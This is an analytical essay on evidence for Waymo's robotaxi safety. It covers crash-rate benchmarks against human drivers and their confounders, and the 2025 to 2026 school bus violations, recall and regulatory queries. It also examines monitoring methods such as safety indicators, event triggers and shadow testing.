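A collision between two vehicles is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate is based on the number of its own vehicles that crash, so it should be compared with the human rate of 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to human drivers.

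The choice of streets matters even more. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8. If it has 2.4 crashes per million miles, it is 14% better by the first benchmark and 50% better by the second. Waymo weights its benchmark by location in this way, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban regions. The effect is visible in the rates of injury crashes per million miles:

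| City | Waymo's cars, by IIHS | Human drivers, by IIHS | Waymo's cars, by Waymo | Human drivers, by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Both sources arrive at 81% or 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Waymo's page counts more than twice as many injury crashes per mile on both sides of the comparison, because it includes every alleged injury and then raises the human rate to match. (It also covers a longer period, and Atlanta.)

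In San Francisco the two human benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, while the IIHS region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, so the IIHS benchmark is probably too low there. This may be why Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. Another possible reason, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), is that people judge inconsistently which crashes to report to the police. But the benchmark of 6.71 depends heavily on Waymo's adjustments, so I trust the 90% reduction it implies less than the overall figure.

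Part of the adjustment accounts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Each reported crash therefore counts as 1 / (1 − 0.32) = 1.47 crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that underreporting may vary between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the estimate. It doesn't apply this correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which should make those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

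Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low for a fair comparison. Differences in speed limits may make it too high, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

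The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average doesn't show an absence of unreasonable risk, and Teoh and colleagues agree. A comparison with professional drivers would be stricter. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, made a comparison with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Waymo replies that no public data on such drivers cover the full range of crash outcomes.

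### Fault and empty cars

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which it calls a legal question. Counting them all is also better for a safety case, because a car that brakes for a shadow may help cause a crash even if the law blames the driver who runs into it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes.

Insurance claims give some independent evidence about liability. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with recent models that have modern assistance systems, so the age of the human-driven cars explains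 little of the difference.

Part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes may come from cars that had no one inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo answers that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply, because the airbag reduction is similar, at 82%.

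### Many versions, five cities

Waymo's crash record combines data from every software version its cars have used. The company defends this by pointing out that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that studies of emergency braking routinely combine data from several manufacturers. This is reasonable for judging the technology's effect on traffic, but a safety case concerns a single software version.

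Outsiders can better estimate how safe Waymo's current software is by subtracting one data release from the next, which leaves only the most recent miles. An earlier copy of Waymo's page gives data to December 2025, and a later release extends to June 2026. Across the nine types of injury crash listed in both, the count rose from 111 to 167, while the number expected of human drivers rose from 645 to 989. Waymo's cars therefore had 56 of these crashes over the additional 100 million miles, where 344 would be expected of human drivers. That is 84% fewer, compared with 83% fewer up to December 2025. The comparison is only approximate, because Waymo sometimes revises its data and methods between releases, but it shows no sign that the cars got worse as the service grew.

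Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so a sudden deterioration would show up quickly in minor crashes. In four weeks they would normally have about 11 injury crashes, and about 21 if new software doubled the rate. A doubling of serious crashes would raise the expected number over the same period only from 0.2 to 0.4, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Changes in the reporting rules can also affect the counts. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a damage threshold for reporting (Waymo, 2025). Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments remained reportable, so the threshold mainly affects the count of trivial crashes.

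A good overall average can hide a problem in a new city such as Atlanta, which accounts for only 8.6 million of the 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars there had about seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from the benchmark, which is a clear reduction. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries there, but human drivers would have had only 1.9 such crashes over that distance. That number is too small for zero crashes to be strong evidence, and a record of 170 million miles without a death has the same weakness.

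The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

### Who did the counting

Waymo employees wrote the main studies, but the papers went through peer review, the crash counts come from mandatory reports to NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any injury or airbag crash is missing. Companies can break the reporting rules, and NHTSA penalized Cruise, a former competitor, for failing to report a pedestrian crash in full. Still, it would be difficult to conceal enough crashes to change the result.

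The mileage is harder to check. Companies don't have to report it, and only Waymo publishes enough for a comparison, so the IIHS study had to use Waymo's figures too. (Two of its researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such studies.) However, if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the 68% reduction would still be 65%. To erase the reduction, the real mileage would have to be less than a third of the published figure.

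*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of crashes that each type makes up, which requires no mileage data. A type that has declined more than the rest becomes a smaller share, and the paper reports that the results of this method agree in direction with Waymo's results by crash type. The method can't confirm the overall reduction, because the shares would stay the same if all types declined by the same proportion.

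IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that current federal data are not good enough for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and they consider it unsustainable to read hundreds of descriptions by hand.

### A simulated careful driver

A benchmark can also be a model of one good driver instead of an average of all drivers. Waymo and the Delft University of Technology developed such a model, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Waymo (2026) calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimize surprise. According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, it simulates how a careful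 and competent driver updates beliefs as a situation develops and handles uncertainty about others' intentions.

An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Kusano and colleagues note that no real person can always be in that state, so the standard is stricter than the human average. Testers put the model and the driving software into the same simulated emergency, such as a car running a red light, and compare the outcomes. They can do this before release, and for situations so rare that they would take decades to appear in a crash record.

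The comparison begins only once there is a conflict, however. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applied the NIEON model to reconstructed fatal collisions, separates staying out of conflicts from responding to them, and examines only the response. The crash rate depends on both:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × probability of a crash in a conflict

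Suppose the reference driver crashes in 20% of conflicts and the automated car in 10%. If the automated car gets into three times as many conflicts, perhaps because it brakes for no reason, it still crashes 1.5 times as often. The simulation also has to reproduce the car's perception errors. If it gives the software a perfect list of surrounding objects, the car may react faster than the reference driver to a pedestrian its network would have missed on a real road.

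### What a crash rate says about perception

A perception error may not lead to an injury, because a second sensor may catch it, the planning software may already have slowed the car, or the pedestrian may jump back. The crash rate reflects all of these, so it is the right measure for the people on the street, but it makes perception faults hard to see.

Suppose a network dangerously loses track of a pedestrian once every five million miles, and one in ten of these failures ends in an injury. The failures would then account for 0.02 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled the failure rate, a developer counting all injury crashes would need about 13 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at 95% confidence. Counting only pedestrian injuries would reduce this to about 600 million miles, and counting the failures themselves would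 reduce it to about 50 million, provided someone can find them in the recordings.

Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and their rate is only 48% lower than for human drivers. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS sample, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. These collisions could result from false braking or from a human driver looking at a phone behind a robotaxi stopped at a red light, and the crash count doesn't separate the two causes. The count also excludes violations in which nobody is hit, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus.

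A crash record also could not have justified putting the first cars on the road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), published the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, analysed 6.1 million miles of automated driving there and included simulated "what if" collisions. At the current Phoenix benchmark, average human drivers would have a 54% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether software is safe enough, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

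## Stopped school buses: what field reports found and whether the repair worked

Illegally passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even when nobody is hit, because a child may be about to step out from behind it. All 50 American states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, often after stopping or slowing down. The company updated its software within about two months, but a year later regulators were still asking whether the update had worked.

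### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and rated the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

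In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's software flags possible violations, the contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

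By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. It asked the company to stop driving during the hours when students use the buses. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

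Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December. Its field monitoring found the first known event, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The report doesn't name the city, so this may be the Atlanta incident or a different one. In October, Waymo's engineers analyzed a rise in the rate of such events and found a fault. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo recalled the 3,067 vehicles in December, they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

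### Prediction, planning and perhaps perception

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After most of the fleet received it in mid-September, the software could wrongly register a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way. In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the fault lay in prediction and planning, not perception. The repair stopped the software from ranking the need to clear the way above the need to wait.

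This explanation doesn't cover every case. Waymo had received 20 citations from Austin by 1 December, but the recall notice of 10 December linked only 12 citations to the fault. At least eight others had a different cause, or Waymo had not yet traced them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release can't have resulted from it.

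One later case clearly had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

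The November update could not have prevented this violation, because the car acted on a wrong answer. The question suggests that the software could not tell whether the signals were on, which is a perception problem. In early December, Waymo had tested two of its cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours, in a session it described as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Perception problems may therefore have contributed to the later incidents, but federal investigators have not yet determined what caused them.

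### A majority after the repair date

Austin recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December, before the one in January. The NTSB added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

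NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the remedy, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing, quotes the words "a majority" and gives the dividing date as 17 November 2025. It also says the filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total confidential.

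Outsiders therefore can't check NHTSA's statement, and the published cases don't show the majority it describes. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, 19 of which came before the district's November letter. NHTSA's majority presumably includes cases from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

The repair may have helped even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine school weeks, and the period afterwards may be much longer. Suppose there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, when the growing fleet encountered twice as many buses per week. Sixty percent of the violations would have come after the repair, but the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than three quarters.

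The Austin numbers are too small to show whether the repair worked. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 14 school weeks, then five violations in roughly the next five weeks. If the weekly rate had not changed, the chance of seeing five or fewer in the later period would be about one in three. The counts are compatible with anything from a fall of almost 80% in the weekly rate to a doubling. Waymo claimed a "material improvement" in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, but gave no figures there.

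### How many buses would be enough

Showing that a repair helped takes much less evidence than showing that it was good enough. Suppose the cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 1,000 before the repair, and the accepted rate is one in 10,000. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate has fallen takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the failure-free formula, and showing that it is acceptable takes about 30,000. A staged test can supply few of these encounters. If the two cars in Austin had made 200 approaches without an error, this would have shown only that the rate was below one in 67, and only for those buses in that parking lot.

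The encounters also have to include different bus models, approaches from side streets, multilane roads and dark mornings in the proportions that occur in service. Repeated encounters with the same bus at the same stop provide less evidence because they are similar, like successive images from a video.

Blad reports that in January, Waymo's chief safety officer put the number of encounters at "thousands" per week across the United States. At 3,000 a week, collecting 30,000 would take ten school weeks. Austin alone recorded about one violation per school week after the repair, so if there were fewer than 10,000 encounters a week nationally, the national violation rate was probably above one in 10,000. If the company's count includes buses that had not extended their stop arms, the rate per stopped bus was higher.

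Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November, or 60,000 encounters at 3,000 a week. Having no citations in that many encounters would support a violation rate below one in 20,000 if every violation led to a citation. But a citation normally requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby. If only a tenth of the encounters had either, the record covers 6,000 encounters and supports a rate below one in 2,000. The record is also better evidence about the software in use since March than about the November update, which is the subject of the recall query.

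Comparisons with human drivers also require the number of encounters with stopped buses. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passes of school buses a year, but this can't be converted to a rate without knowing how often drivers correctly stopped. In Austin, Waymo received 24 of more than 7,000 citations, or about one in 290. If Waymo's cars made up less than one in 290 of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses, they broke the law more often per encounter than other vehicles did.

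An assistant chief of the district's police made a different comparison, saying that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because one software system drives a whole fleet and encounters far more buses than any one person. It is still relevant to the repair, because a fine may persuade a human driver to be more careful, but the fleet's behavior changes only when engineers change the software, the map or the rules for using it.

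### Indicators and triggers

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, even if no one has been hurt.

The indicator for the claim that the car waits for school buses could be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters. At 3,000 encounters a week and a true rate of one in 10,000, the fleet would average 0.3 violations a week. The chance of three or more in one week would be only about 0.4%, so three violations would justify an investigation. A developer can also track earlier warning signs, such as how often the car begins to move while the stop arm is out and then stops again. Waymo's engineers apparently found the fault by tracking illegal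 passes, since they were analyzing an increased rate of them, according to the recall notice.

To calculate an indicator, the developer has to find the relevant moments in the recordings. A fleet records far more sensor data than people can watch, so the software uses event triggers, which are rules that select short recordings for storage or review. Typical triggers are hard braking, a disagreement between camera and lidar, and a request for remote assistance. For school buses, a trigger could select every recording in which the car passes a bus while the car's software reports an extended stop arm. Engineers can then label each recording, look for the cause and search the stored data for similar cases.

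They can also add the case to a test set, varying the light, the bus and the path of approach, and test every later version of the software on it. This guards against the return of a known fault but doesn't show how often the car fails in service.

### Testing new software without giving it control

In shadow testing, a new version of the software runs in the car alongside the current one. It receives the same sensor data and makes its own decisions, but it doesn't control the car. The developer reviews the moments when the two versions' decisions differ. The new version encounters situations as often as they occur in real traffic, and its wrong decisions harm nobody.

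This method suits bus violations because the error is visible in a single decision. If the current software waits and the new version would drive on while the arm is out, engineers have found the fault and don't need to know what would have happened next. A version that makes this mistake in one of 1,000 encounters would have a 95% chance of making it at least once in 3,000, which might take about a week at Waymo's volume. The mistake would be noticed only if somebody compared this particular decision or a general rule flagged any large disagreement between the two versions.

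Shadow testing works less well when the outcome depends on how traffic reacts because, as in a replayed log, other vehicles don't respond to the new version's decisions. Engineers then need simulation to work out how the scene would continue. Shadow testing also uses computing power in the car, and it won't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

### What the car can't report about itself

A trigger for passing an extended stop arm works only if the network detects the arm. If the network classifies the vehicle as an ordinary parked bus, the log will show a car correctly driving around it, and the missed arm will be logged only if some other source reveals it. Triggers also find mainly the cases their designers thought of, so a rule about stop arms won't select a car that passes a crossing guard.

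In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, asks whether the violations had been happening all along without Waymo catching them or acting on them. He thinks other companies should ask themselves how they would learn of such behavior before it appeared on social media. The recall notice partly answers his question about Waymo, since field monitoring found an event that brought no citation, but it doesn't show how many events the monitoring missed.

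The bus cameras can help estimate the total number of violations, because they record a violation whether or not the car detects the arm. Suppose the cameras in one city record 20 violations and the company's own monitoring detects 30, with 15 in both sets. The monitoring has then detected 15 of the 20 violations on camera, or 75%. If it detects the same share of all violations, the total is about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

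With monitoring that finds only 75% of violations, 30,000 encounters without a recorded violation support a rate below one in 7,500. The company would need 40,000 such encounters to support a rate below one in 10,000. The 75% estimate assumes that the two sources miss violations independently, which fails if, for example, fog hides the car from the bus's camera and also hides the stop arm from the car.

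Some school buses carry cameras that record violations, but few other hazards do. To find errors involving those hazards, a developer can reprocess stored recordings with a larger network that is too slow for the car, compare what several cars recorded at the same place, or follow up complaints. People can also review a random sample of recordings that set off no trigger. Only this last check doesn't depend on a person or system noticing a problem first, but it takes a lot of reviewing to find rare errors. Reviewing 3,000 bus encounters without finding a missed violation shows only that such misses occur in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters.

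### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. Under the version in force since June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or hit a pedestrian. They must report minor crashes monthly if the damage exceeds a threshold. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

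Passing a school bus without hitting anything doesn't require a crash report, which helps explain why the Atlanta investigation began with a media report a month after the incident. NHTSA can demand much more once an investigation is open. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company first learned of each incident, and how it monitors whether its cars obey the signals on buses. It also requested video of violations that the crash-reporting order didn't cover.

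The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers, as a condition of approval, to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. These include some events without a crash, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. The United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving also include in-service monitoring and reporting, alongside audits, simulation, track tests and road tests.
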